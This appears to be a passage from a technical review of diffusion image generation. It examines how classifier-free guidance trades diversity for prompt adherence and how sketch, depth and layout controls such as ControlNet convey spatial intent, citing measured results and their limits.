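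The Vendi score falls at first and then recovers. Jiang and Ma attribute the recovery to distorted colours, broken objects and odd textures, which scatter the pictures in feature space and inflate the score, rather than to real variety. The same caution probably applies to Chen and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model, because diversity scores don't distinguish varied ideas from varied damage. In their tests, LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, rose slightly from 0.596 to 0.605 as a constant γ went from 5 to 9.

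### How less common kinds of picture disappear

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains the loss by following a sample from noise to picture. The paper assumes that the pictures matching a prompt form several clusters, or modes, of different sizes. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", a larger cluster might show toys on a table, and a smaller one might show life-size cows in a field.

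At the start of sampling, noise hides the clusters, so the prediction with the prompt can only point towards their size-weighted average, which lies nearer the toys. Guidance moves samples towards that average faster but overshoots it, because its target is γ times the average.

The clusters then separate, and each region of noisy pictures leads to one of them. For two clusters, Jin and colleagues proved that the smaller one keeps a region that leads to it however high γ is. Guidance at this stage speeds samples along without redirecting them from one cluster to the other. But few samples are still in the smaller cluster's region. Each point beyond the average has a neighbourhood from which every sample ends up in the larger cluster, and this neighbourhood is larger for points farther from the average. So the early push causes the loss of diversity, although the cows in the field only visibly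 drop out later.

Late in sampling, each sample is close to one cluster, and guidance pulls it harder towards that cluster's centre. Two samples in the same cluster therefore end up closer together than they would without guidance. The images get cleaner, but small differences in pose, texture and detail shrink.

Jin and colleagues tested for both losses in real image models. For "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance gave mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, whether it was applied throughout or only at the start. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied rooms and palettes. To test the late stage, they ran a prompt for a futuristic city to an intermediate step, added small random changes, and continued. The finished pictures differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103 with weak guidance to the end and 0.0025 with strong guidance at the end, where the flying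 cars were nearly identical. Each test used a single prompt, so the results illustrate the theory more than they show how often it holds.

A small experiment by Jiang and Ma shows the same thing using exact scores instead of a neural network. Their data consist of ten points spaced evenly on a circle, and the condition makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. All four should come up equally often. With constant guidance at γ = 3, the rarest of the four came up about two thirds as often as the most common one, and at γ = 9 only a tenth as often. The two outer points almost vanished, although they satisfied the condition as well as the inner two. This matters for intent because a person might want one of those outer points, and no measure of adherence would detect its absence.

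### An exact solution with two clusters

Pfrommer and colleagues exactly solved a one-dimensional case that shows how their two effects, magnified features and a pull towards the picture made from zero noise, work together. The case has two equally large clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Its unconditional distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

At γ = 3, the magnified clusters lie at −9 and 9 and have variance 3. But to fill them out, the sampler would have to start from noise with variance 3 too. It starts from ordinary noise with variance 1, so pictures that need large starting noise come up too rarely and pictures that need little come up too often. The exact correction to the magnified distribution at γ = 3 is

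W(x) = √3 exp(−[Φ⁻¹(F(x))]²)

F(x) is the share of the magnified distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the right-hand cluster this gives:

- At the centre, x = 9, F is 0.75 and W is 1.10, so the density hardly changes.
- One standard deviation further in, at x = 7.27, F is 0.58 and W is 1.66.
- One standard deviation further out, at x = 10.73, F is 0.92 and W is 0.24.

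The cluster therefore leans inward, and its median moves from 9 to about 8.1, which is still far beyond 3, where the pictures matching the prompt actually lie.

The inward pull comes from this preference for small starting noise. In this symmetrical case, the zero-noise picture lies at 0, and both clusters shift towards it equally. In general, the zero-noise picture belongs to one of the clusters, which then gains at the expense of the others. The penalty on a picture grows with the square of the starting noise it needs, multiplied by (γ − 1)/2γ, which is 1/3 at γ = 3 and never reaches 1/2. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that a picture's distance from the zero-noise picture limits the noise it needs. Together, these two limits cap the concentration, however high γ goes.

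The two theories disagree about whether guidance reduces the variation within a cluster. In the example above, the middle half of the right-hand cluster spans about 1.8 units with guidance and 1.35 without, so the variation grows. Jin and colleagues predict that it shrinks. The theories differ because Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the clusters and the unconditional distribution have the same variance, in which case guidance pushes equally everywhere inside a cluster and doesn't squeeze it. They call this assumption unrealistic, since pictures in general vary more than pictures of one thing. The late squeeze that Jin and colleagues describe is therefore probably real in image models.

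Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, and two ImageNet models they trained themselves. For each of four text prompts and four ImageNet classes, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength γ, up to γ = 12, reusing the same starting noise throughout. Stronger guidance pushed the images outward along the directions predicted by the theory and had no net effect along random directions. The distributions also leaned inward at high γ, as in the two-cluster case.

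They then tested which pictures become more common as guidance gets stronger. Starting from zero noise often gives a badly damaged image, because the network never saw such an input in training, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise, which determines the layout. They looked for prompts whose unguided pictures split between two outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept 29 of 54 candidates, made 512 pictures of each at every guidance strength, and had a vision-language model label them. The outcome shown by the nearly zero-noise picture became more common as γ rose, though some pictures with the other outcome remained even at γ = 12. They feature the five prompts with the largest increase, so the usual effect is smaller than in those examples. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, because it shows that guidance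 makes outcomes more one-sided even for details unrelated to the prompt, such as which way a fox faces.

### Saturated colours, new compositions and worse samples

Jin and colleagues' account of the early stage probably also explains the garish colours of strongly guided pictures. A sample heading for γ times the average ends up with values that are too large, which produce strong colours and harsh contrast. In Jiang and Ma's test, saturation passed the level of real photographs (0.33) between γ = 11 and γ = 15.

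Strong guidance does more damage when sampling uses fewer, larger steps. At γ = 9 with 10 network evaluations, Jin and colleagues measured an ImageReward of 0.22 and an FID of 39.0. With 20 evaluations, these improved to 0.82 and 29.1. Saturation fell only from 0.57 to 0.48, so smaller steps don't remove the colour problem. Jiang and Ma used only 8 steps in their main tests, so their figures for the highest strengths are close to a worst case.

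People who raise γ usually want to correct one thing in a picture and keep the rest, but Chen and colleagues show that they may get a different picture. For the prompt "A man is in a kitchen making pizzas", raising γ from 2 to 9 with the same starting noise changed the composition, the style and the arrangement of objects. If the race organiser likes how her bicycles lean on the fence but wants whiter frames, stronger guidance may whiten the frames but also remove the fence.

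To find out when this happens, Chen and colleagues switched guidance on for only part of the sampling. Guidance at high noise changed the overall layout most. At medium noise it moved the picture towards the prompt while keeping more of its original structure, and at low noise it mainly changed local details. Strong early guidance can work against the prompt. For "a photo of four cups" at a constant γ = 9, an ambiguous dark patch in an early estimate of the picture turned into a fifth cup, which later steps refined instead of removing. With weaker early guidance, the patch faded and the final picture had four cups. This one example doesn't establish that weak early guidance improves counting in general.

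The benefit of guidance also holds only on average, so an individual picture can still come out worse. The theorem of Jiao and colleagues about 1/p(c|x), the reciprocal of the classifier's probability, holds for any given starting noise, but it averages over the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds as it runs. The improvement builds up during sampling in proportion to both the squared difference between the scores with and without the prompt and the current value of 1/p(c|x).

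### Do the remedies remove the tradeoff?

Users want a set of pictures to be consistent with the prompt, diverse and realistic. For a given model, each guidance setting yields some amount of each quality. The settings that no other setting beats on all three make up the frontier. A remedy can move the model to another point on this frontier, where lowering γ would have given much the same result, or it can improve the frontier itself by reaching better combinations than any guidance setting could before.

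**Changing the strength during sampling.** Both theories of the loss suggest guiding less at the beginning. The simplest schedule, interval guidance, applies guidance only in a middle range of noise levels and uses γ = 1 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues instead learned one strength per step. They took the sharpened target as the ideal and adjusted the schedule to bring the sampler's real output closer to it. This amounts to rewarding pictures that fit the condition and charging for distance from the original data. Learning a schedule took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the result was weak guidance at high noise and stronger guidance later. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, schedules with the same average strength compare as follows, with precision standing for realism and recall for diversity:

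| Schedule | Average γ | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.2 | 80.3% | 78.3% | 1.83 |
| Interval | 1.2 | 82.2% | 79.9% | 1.41 |
| Learned | 1.2 | 82.0% | 79.7% | 1.45 |
| Constant | 2 | 89.7% | 70.4% | 5.54 |
| Interval | 2 | 85.1% | 73.6% | 3.53 |
| Learned | 2 | 85.9% | 76.9% | 2.38 |

At an average guidance strength of 1.2, interval guidance and the learned schedule both beat constant guidance in every column. At an average of 2, constant guidance still has the highest precision, but a straight line between the two constant settings gives a basis for comparison. At the learned schedule's precision, this line gives a recall of about 73.6%, while the learned schedule reaches 76.9%. Interval guidance falls slightly below the line, so at this strength it performs roughly like a lower constant γ. The learned schedule still loses recall and gains precision as its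 average strength rises from 1.2 to 2.

The gains are smaller for text prompts. On SDXL at an average guidance scale of 9, the learned schedule improved FID from 26.07 to 25.38, CLIPScore from 0.3616 to 0.3620 and LPIPS from 0.605 to 0.609. The last two changes are tiny, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars. Interval guidance had the highest LPIPS (0.617), meaning the most variation, but the lowest CLIPScore (0.357), so it traded prompt adherence for diversity.

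Jin and colleagues got larger improvements from a schedule that rises linearly to a peak in the middle and then falls. With 10 evaluations and a nominal γ of 5, it reached an ImageReward of 0.935, an FID of 27.7 and a diversity score of 1.16, compared with 0.894, 28.3 and 1.07 for the best constant setting in their comparison, γ = 3. CLIPScore was almost the same, 0.319 against 0.320. The schedule therefore improved diversity and realism with almost no loss of consistency, at least for this model and this small number of steps.

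Jiang and Ma derived their schedule from their formula for the guided distribution. The formula multiplies guidance by the noise rate, which in a standard diffusion model is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant γ acts mostly at the start of sampling. They divide the extra guidance by the noise rate. They then reduce it while the sample is still almost pure noise and again at the very end, where the network's errors have the largest effect, so most of the guidance falls in the middle.

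The new schedule works well against oversaturation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at γ = 23, it lowered saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the level of real photographs, and raised ImageReward from −0.33 to 0.03. It did much less for diversity, and the Vendi score still dropped from 6.81 to 5.24 as γ rose from 3 to 23. At a nominal γ of 7, the schedule had a CLIPScore of 31.08 and a Vendi score of 5.71. Interpolating between constant guidance at 3 and 7 gives a Vendi score of about 5.6 for the same CLIPScore, which is hardly different. The schedule therefore lets users raise the guidance strength without ruining the images, but at ordinary strengths they still lose about as much diversity for the same adherence to the prompt.

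Interval guidance improved FID from 39.0 to 28.4 in Jin and colleagues' test at γ = 9, but worsened it from 82 to 111 in Jiang and Ma's test at γ = 23. Comparing schedules means little without knowing what each test held equal, and these two seem to differ in total guidance. Jiang and Ma keep the total fixed, so an interval covering 60% of the steps needs a strength of nearly 38 inside it. Jin and colleagues' interval guidance produced less saturated images at γ = 9 than constant guidance did at γ = 3, which suggests that their version applied less guidance overall.

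Autoguidance changes what guidance pushes away from. It replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one from a weaker version of the same model, which is also given the prompt. The difference between the two predictions then represents what the better model has learned and the weaker one hasn't, instead of what the prompt adds. This should reduce the exaggeration of whatever is typical of the prompt. But Pfrommer and colleagues' solution also covers this case, since it only requires the second prediction to be a coarser approximation than the first. If their account is right, autoguidance still magnifies features and favours the zero-noise picture.

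To reduce oversaturation, adaptive projected guidance weakens the part of the push parallel to the prediction with the prompt. It keeps the ordinary second prediction. In Jin and colleagues' test at γ = 9 with 10 evaluations, it raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.43 but left saturation at 0.58. Adding their schedule raised ImageReward to 0.94 and halved the saturation, so most of the improvement came from the schedule.

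**Choosing a strength for each prompt.** Zhang and Li (2025), in *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to predict from a prompt which guidance strength will score best on SDXL. The default is γ = 5, but "a white car" came out better at 3 and a fruit plate with a long list of fruits at 8. Over 3,000 captions, choosing the strength this way improved FID from 31.04 to 30.74 and CLIPScore from 0.31 to 0.33. Without guidance, the scores were 62.44 and 0.27.

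When Zhang and Li trained the predictor on scores from only two of their measures, FID was 31.81, worse than with the default. They don't report diversity for the finished system. The method can't improve the trade-off for a single prompt, because it picks a constant strength that a user could have tried by hand. Its advantage is that simple prompts no longer get a strength chosen for complicated ones.

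If the inward pull arises because the sampler starts from too little noise, more noise should undo it. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this by multiplying the variance of the starting noise by γ. The resulting pictures had serious artifacts because the networks weren't trained on noise of that size. The ordinary guided pictures looked more uniform in layout and style by comparison. This fits the theory, but the artifacts keep the change from being a working method for users.

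A gentler option is to keep the noise at its normal size and choose a batch of starting points that differ in coarse structure. When Pfrommer and colleagues removed more and more of that structure, the pictures converged on one centred composition, so this structure evidently accounts for much of the variety in layout. A well-spread batch should show a user more of the pictures the guided sampler can produce, but it wouldn't bring back those that the sampler could produce only from unusually large noise.

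Good guidance schedules improve the trade-off between diversity and quality, most clearly on ImageNet, and remove much of the colour damage. But stronger guidance still reduces diversity or quality with all of them. Much of this evidence comes from older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and often from very short sampling runs, where constant guidance performs worst.

### When does the lost diversity matter?

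Lost diversity matters most to someone who wants a less common kind of picture that fits the prompt. Suppose that 30% of unguided pictures for the organiser's prompt show life-size cows. Four tries then have a 76% chance of producing at least one. If guidance reduces the share to 5%, that chance falls to 19%, so retrying is a poor remedy. The organiser can still ask for life-size cows in the prompt, if she realises that they are missing.

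Low diversity may also make it harder for undecided people to work out what they want. Wen and colleagues found that questions about pictures helped users discover their preferences, and a varied set of pictures can plausibly do the same. Sixteen near-copies give an undecided user almost nothing to choose between, and the user may assume the model can make only that composition.

Ho and Salimans also raise the concern that guidance can make subjects that are already rare in the training data, such as an under-represented group or style, rarer still, because it favours what is common among the pictures for a prompt. Lowering γ would help, but some distilled models have no strength setting, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a distilled model inherits whatever skew guidance introduced in its teacher.

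In other cases the loss of diversity is harmless or even welcome. Some of the variety in unguided images consists of errors, such as smeared faces and bicycles with three wheels. When a prompt already specifies everything the user cares about, the remaining differences don't matter to them. And someone who needs a clear picture of an ordinary apple, and will take the first good one, loses nothing if the model draws nearly the same apple every time.

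## How exactly do sketches, poses and layouts convey what a person wants?

Guidance can only strengthen what a prompt already conveys, and prompts convey little about where things go. Suppose the race organiser wants the leftmost bicycle tilted against the second fence post, with its front wheel cut off by the edge of the poster. Describing that takes a long sentence, and the model has probably seen few captions like it, but a sketch can show it in a dozen lines. Researchers call this kind of input structural conditioning. It can be an edge map, a depth map (how far away each point is), a stick-figure pose, a segmentation map that labels each region with an object, or a set of boxes.

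Words specify position poorly because a phrase like "in front of" fits thousands of layouts. An edge map of 512 by 512 pixels marks each of 262,144 points as edge or not edge. Words also reach the image network without a location, so attention has to match each one to a region. A map doesn't need this matching because its top left corner corresponds to the top left corner of the picture. As a result, matching a mental image by text alone often takes many rounds of editing the prompt and inspecting the pictures, as Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) describe in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. But a map is just as precise where the person drew badly or had no opinion.

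### How ControlNet adds a map

ControlNet, the method that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala developed, gives an existing text-to-image model a spatial input. Simply training the model further on pictures paired with maps is risky. The largest datasets for a particular kind of map hold about 100,000 pictures, some 50,000 times fewer than the collection behind Stable Diffusion, and a large model trained on so few can forget much of what it knew. ControlNet gets round this as follows:

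1. Freeze the original model, so that training can't change its weights.
2. Copy the first half of the network, which condenses the noisy image into compact features, together with the middle block. Only the copy and its connections will learn.
3. Shrink the map to the size of the compressed image with a small extra network, and feed it to the copy along with the noisy image.
4. Add the copy's outputs to the features in the second half of the frozen model, which expands them back into a full image.
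5. Make every connection between the copy and the original start with weights of zero.

For a single block of the network, the calculation is

y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θ_z1); Θ_c); Θ_z2)

Here x stands for the features entering the block, c is the map after shrinking, and F is the block's computation, with frozen weights Θ in the original and trainable weights Θ_c in the copy. Z is a zero-initialised connection, used twice with separate weights. At the start of training both connections return zero, so y_c equals F(x; Θ) and the system behaves exactly like the unchanged model.

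A connection that starts at zero can still learn. Its output is wu + b, where u is the incoming feature, and the slope of that output with respect to w is u, which isn't zero. The first training update moves the outer connection off zero, and after that the error signal can reach the copy and the inner connection. When Zhang and colleagues started these connections from random weights instead, the results fell to about the level of a simpler version with a single layer in place of each copied block. They conclude that the early noise had destroyed what the copy inherited.

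Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction objective with the map as an additional input. Half of the prompts are blank, which pushes the copy to recognise objects from the map alone. The model suddenly starts following the map, usually within 10,000 training steps. In one run this happened at step 6,133.

Users can also set how strongly the map influences the image. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SmartControl*, write this setting as h + αh_cond, where h is a feature of the frozen model and h_cond is what ControlNet adds to it. At α = 1 the map has the influence it had in training, and at α = 0 it has none. The guidance strength γ instead exaggerates the gap between two finished predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. The two settings interact. When the prompt is blank, adding the map to both predictions leaves guidance no difference to amplify, while adding it to only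 one makes guidance amplify the map far too much. Zhang and colleagues add it to only one and scale each connection's weight according to its resolution to reduce this effect.

In a test of ControlNet, 12 people ranked the pictures that five methods made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet had the highest average ranks, 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch. Two of the five methods were versions of an older one, Sketch-Guided Diffusion, with different strengths of edge guidance. Doubling the strength raised its fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its quality from 3.21 to 2.52. The ranks only compare the five methods with one another, so they don't measure whether any picture matched what the person who drew the sketch had in mind.

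T2I-Adapter, which appeared at the same time, does not use the large copy. Its lightweight encoder turns the map into features that the sampler adds to the frozen model, according to *SketchingReality* (Bourouis, Bessmeltsev and Gryaditskaya, 2026). One setting controls how much the sampler adds, and another limits the addition to the early, noisy part of sampling. GLIGEN instead adds new trainable parameters to the model's attention layers, and users give it labelled boxes. Each box sets an object's position and size, while the model determines its outline.

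### Checking the picture against the map

A picture's fidelity to a map is easier to measure than its fidelity to a sentence. A program extracts a new map from the finished picture, using the same kind of detector that made the input map, and compares the two. For segmentation maps, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Zhang and colleagues measured an IoU of 0.35 for ControlNet, against 0.31 for the best earlier method. Real photographs scored only 0.58 because the detector makes mistakes, so 0.58 is the realistic upper limit.

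Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlNet++*, ran this test on a range of methods and found them all well short of the ceiling. These are the results for older models of the Stable Diffusion family:

| Method | Segmentation, IoU in % (higher is better) | Hard edges, F1 in % (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-Adapter | 12.6 | 23.7 | 48.4 |
| GLIGEN | 23.8 | 26.9 | 38.8 |
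| ControlNet | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.9 |
| ControlNet++ | 43.6 | 37.0 | 28.3 |

Real photographs score 50.7% on the segmentation test, and turning up the control strength didn't bring generated images up to that score. In the examples Li and colleagues show, it left the wrong details in place and could badly distort the picture.

Li and colleagues got better results by training the model on the same measure they used to test it. ControlNet++ adds a second term to the training objective, the mismatch between the input map and the map extracted from the model's own picture. Generating complete pictures for this comparison would take about 340 gigabytes of memory for a 50-step sample, so they add a little noise to a training photograph, remove it in a single step, and extract the map from the result. They also keep the ordinary objective, because the new term alone ruins the images.

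The gain in segmentation and depth is convincing, because one detector supplied the training signal and a different, stronger one did the scoring. For edges the same detector did both, so part of that gain may be specific to that detector. Training with a poor detector doesn't help. With the weakest of three, the segmentation score was 32.0, slightly below that of plain ControlNet. When 20 people chose the best of four methods, they picked ControlNet++ 76.8% of the time for fit to the map, but only about a quarter of the time for image quality and fit to the text, which is what chance would give. Some other scores got slightly worse, with CLIPScore falling for edge and depth maps and FID (lower is better) rising from 14.7 to 18.2 for hard edges.

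Re-extracting the map from a generated image and comparing it with the input measures how closely the image follows the map, but not whether the map showed what the person wanted. An image that exactly copies a slip of the pen therefore gets a perfect score.

### When the map and the prompt disagree

People rarely have a map of exactly the picture they imagine, so they borrow one from a similar photograph. When Liu and colleagues gave ControlNet a map taken from a deer and a prompt asking for a horse, it produced a horse with antlers at full strength. Lowering the strength gradually makes the subject match the prompt, but at zero the pose is lost too. They tried six strengths on carefully prepared map and prompt pairs of this kind and found an acceptable picture for only 60% to 70% of the pairs. Sometimes different parts of the picture needed different strengths. In one example, Spider-Man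 came out right at 0.6 and the background at 0.4.

*SemanticControl* (Joung, Chae and Kim, 2025) tested a harsher mismatch, pairing 201 maps of people with prompts about something else, such as "a dog is shooting a gun". With edge maps at full strength, the average ImageReward (a prediction of human preference) was −0.79. Lowering the strength to 0.4 raised it to 0.55, and the paper's own method reached 1.03. That method first runs the model on a prompt that fits the map, such as "a man is holding the guitar", and records which regions attend to which words. It then keeps the map's influence where this prompt and the intended one agree (the holding and the guitar), reduces it elsewhere, and gives "dog plushie", which replaces "man" in the intended prompt, at least the attention that "man" had. Much of the seemingly unavoidable compromise between map and prompt therefore came from applying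 one strength everywhere.

More recent models have the same problem. *BideDPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 100 cases for each kind of map. A language model writes a simple prompt and a more detailed one, the system derives a map from the simple prompt, and the generator must satisfy both that map and the detailed prompt. A judge model decides whether each picture matches the text. FLUX-Depth and FLUX-Canny are versions of FLUX that take maps, and Union-Pro2 is a ControlNet-style addition.

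| Map | Model | Matches text, no map | Matches text, with map | With map, after BideDPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | FLUX-Depth | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Depth | Union-Pro2 | 79% | 49% | 84% |
| Hard edges | FLUX-Canny | 71% | 33% | 73% |
| Hard edges | Union-Pro2 | 71% | 34% | 68% |
| Soft edges | Union-Pro2 | 73% | 24% | 49% |

Adding an edge map reduced these models' success at following the text by half or more. Depth maps did less harm, perhaps because they don't specify surface detail. These cases are deliberately hard. With ordinary captions and maps from matching photographs, Union-Pro2 succeeded on 83% of depth cases and 78% of edge cases.

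The last column shows results after training on pairs of pictures, one better than the other. In half of the pairs, the better picture fits the text more closely, and in the other half it fits the map more closely. Fit to the map improved too. For Union-Pro2, the depth error fell from 177 to 164 while text success rose from 49% to 84%, or from 42% to 84% as judged by human raters. Training on only the text pairs gave 88% text success but a depth error of 259, and training on only the map pairs gave 59% and 154. Training on both kinds of pairs did nearly as well on each measure as training for that measure alone, so most of these conflicts came from the model and could be resolved. However, the test cases came from a pipeline much like the one that produced the training data, so the gains may be smaller on real users' inputs.

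When the prompt and the map really conflict, one has to take priority. Liu and colleagues assume that the text reflects the user's intention more faithfully and treat the map as a rough guide. Li and colleagues count it as a success when ControlNet++ follows the map despite a contradictory prompt. Neither rule suits everyone. An architect with a measured drawing and a careless prompt wants the drawing to take priority, while someone who used the outline of a deer to get a horse wants the prompt to. Because the inputs look the same in both cases, they don't show which one the user wants followed.

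### Several controls, and models that accept anything

One control often isn't enough. A person may want a particular pose in a particular room, or four named people in four places. Zhang and colleagues add the outputs of two ControlNets without weighting them, and show a successful example with pose and depth. But each ControlNet was trained separately, so the training did nothing to make their outputs compatible.

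General image models instead accept text, photographs and drawings as ordinary inputs, with no separate network for each kind of map. *ProgressNet* (Basu, Utintu and Song, 2026) notes that OpenAI now lets users draw a sketch beside the prompt box. This is much more convenient, and the user can explain in words what the drawing is for, but the model may follow the drawing only loosely. *Canvas-to-Image* (2025) reports that Google's Nano Banana and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit often ignored layout boxes or painted the annotations into the picture. When given people, poses and positions together, they often dropped one of the three. The paper's own system, which was trained for such combinations, did better, as expected on a test designed around them.

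Reference images also seem to make requests harder to follow. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a language model scored how well OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 followed instructions. The average score was 0.88 with text alone, 0.73 with one reference image and 0.79 with several. The tasks differ between the groups, so the images may not account for the whole drop. Both tests cover models from 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

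Bourouis and colleagues asked FLUX.1 Kontext, a general editing model, to turn freehand sketches into photorealistic images, and compared the results with those of specialised methods. Without special training for the task, the model scored better than ControlNet on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for both realism (FID of 132.5 against 135.6) and similarity to the sketch (1.23 against 1.14). Their own method beat it on both, with 122.0 and 1.29. A general model can therefore be a reasonable choice for a rough drawing, although in one example FLUX.1 Kontext failed to put a dog where the grass was.

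### Rough sketches

Many systems that claim to accept sketches learned from edge maps that software traced from photographs. A traced line lies exactly where the object's edge is. People's lines don't. The test sketches of Bourouis and colleagues come from FS-COCO, a dataset for which people looked at a photograph and then drew it from memory in limited time. A forest may be three schematic trees, and a dog may be as big as a car. The same models did far worse on these than on traced sketches:

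| Method | FID, traced | FID, freehand | Similarity to sketch, traced | Similarity to sketch, freehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 124.6 | 135.6 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| ControlNet, SDXL | 112.7 | 174.5 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| T2I-Adapter, SDXL | 102.4 | 159.8 | 1.38 | 0.21 |

The similarity score uses an encoder that can process sketches to compare what the sketch and the picture depict. Its values are meaningful only relative to one another. T2I-Adapter was the best of the three systems with traced lines but far from the best with real drawings. Tests on traced lines are therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle a person's own drawing.

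More control doesn't rescue the sketch. Bourouis and colleagues ran ControlNet on Stable Diffusion 2.1 at six strengths:

| Control strength | FID | Similarity to sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 141.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 138.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 135.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 137.4 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 143.4 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 147.5 | 0.47 |

Above 0.6, pushing the model harder towards the lines makes the picture less like what the lines depict. A strongly enforced wobble stops looking like part of a bear. (The paper's prose names 0.4 as the chosen setting for this model, but its main results match the row for 0.6. The best value is in the middle either way.)

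Fine-tuning ControlNet on real freehand sketches made it worse, because the sketches don't line up with their paired photographs. A sketch with impossible proportions can't line up with any photograph. Bourouis and colleagues therefore train their method to match which objects are in which region, without requiring edges to coincide. The method adjusts only the noisiest 10% of the sampling steps, when the layout forms. In paired comparisons, 23 participants preferred its balance of realism and likeness to ControlNet's in 89% of cases when both used the same base model. Against ControlNet on the stronger SDXL, they preferred the method in 54% of cases and ControlNet in 32%, and were undecided in the rest.

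Basu and colleagues found a related problem by feeding in sketches stroke by stroke. With FLUX and a ControlNet, the images got worse as the sketch gave more information about what the person wanted, and FID doubled between a sketch that was 10% complete and the finished one. The system also reproduced half-drawn strokes in the image, and erased strokes could leave visible traces. Their remedy, ProgressNet, feeds the previous image back in as a memory and blanks out whatever the user erased. Its FID changed by less than one point. These tests used only two sampling steps, which gives the model little chance to correct for a sketch that constrains it too strongly, so the problem may be smaller with more steps.

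### Details that the user never chose

A map has no way to mark which details the user is leaving to the model. *LooseControl* (Bhat, Mitra and Wonka, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a living room and has to provide a depth map. If she enters only the walls, floor and ceiling, ControlNet produces an empty room, because the map shows nothing in front of the walls. If she adds a plain block for the sofa, she gets a block-shaped sofa. To get an ordinary furnished room, she has to supply the depth of everything down to the ornaments, which is about as hard as making the picture. With a text prompt, she could have written "living room" and left the ornaments to the model.

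Lowering the control strength doesn't solve this. Bhat and colleagues still got empty rooms at most of the strengths they tried. Lower strength reduces the map's influence without changing what it specifies, and the user needs a map that specifies less.

LooseControl changes what the depth map means. Ordinary depth control aims for f(I) = D at every point, where D is the input depth map and f(I) is the depth that a detector finds in the picture I. LooseControl's first mode aims for f(I) ≤ D, so the map sets the maximum depth at each point and furniture can stand anywhere in front of the walls. In the second mode, the user places three-dimensional boxes, and each object has to match its box roughly in position, size and orientation. Bhat and colleagues needed only 200 steps of light fine-tuning to adapt an existing ControlNet. To create the training data, they estimated depth from photographs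 of rooms, then replaced the detailed maps with bare walls or boxes while keeping the furnished photographs as the target.

In the LooseControl study, 41 users preferred LooseControl's pictures to ControlNet's more than 95% of the time. The comparison favored LooseControl because ControlNet had not been trained on the kind of input used, but a user who can only draw walls and boxes would have to give ControlNet that same kind of input.

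Looser control reduces precision. Liu and colleagues point out that a box can't convey a pose, since a sitting and a crouching person fit the same box. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LooseControl's depth error was 791, against 332 for ControlNet++, which uses the same generation of base model. The comparison is partly unfair, because LooseControl doesn't aim to match depth exactly. But LooseControl also matched the text slightly less often, in 43% of cases against 49%, so its looser layout didn't improve adherence to the prompt in those tests. Bhat and colleagues add that control over minor objects is weak, and that using many boxes reduces the variety of the results.

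SmartControl, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the detailed map but weakens its influence only where it conflicts with the prompt. A small network compares the model's features with and without the map and predicts a separate α for every location. Training pushes α below 0.2 where the map's object and the prompt's object differ in outline, and above 0.8 in the background. Between 1,000 and 2,000 hand-picked examples were enough for each kind of map. With depth maps, a classifier's confidence that the picture showed the requested object rose from 0.60 under full control to 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the best single strength. The structural distance from the source image also rose, from 0.100 to 0.128, though a single lower strength was worse at 0.136. The method is meant to remove some structure, such as the antlers, but the distance score doesn't distinguish that from losing a pose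 the user wanted to keep.

### A crooked house at three strengths

To illustrate these results, suppose a beginner draws a cottage with the door left of centre, a chimney at the right-hand end and a tree beside it. He cares where these three things go but not what the windows look like, so he leaves the long front wall blank. His walls lean to the left, the roof line wobbles, and the chimney sticks out at a right angle to the slope of the roof. His prompt is "a photograph of a stone cottage".

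At a low control strength, around 0.2, the model works mostly from the prompt and produces much the same picture as it could have without his drawing. The walls stand upright, the stone looks real, and the front has windows, so all of his mistakes are gone. Most of his plan is gone too. The door is in the middle, where cottages usually have it, the chimney may be at either end, and the tree is missing.

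He would probably keep the picture made at a middle strength, around 0.6. The cottage is the right size and in the right place, the door is left of centre, and there is a tree. The walls still lean a little, but this just makes the cottage look old. The exact positions from his sketch are lost, and perhaps the chimney too, because it was small and the model could treat it as part of the roof.

At full conditioning strength, the image follows every line of the sketch. The door, chimney and tree are exactly where the user drew them, the roof sags wherever his pen wobbled, and the chimney juts out sideways. The front wall has no windows because he drew none. Few photographs of stone cottages have such outlines, so the result may look somewhat like a cartoon.

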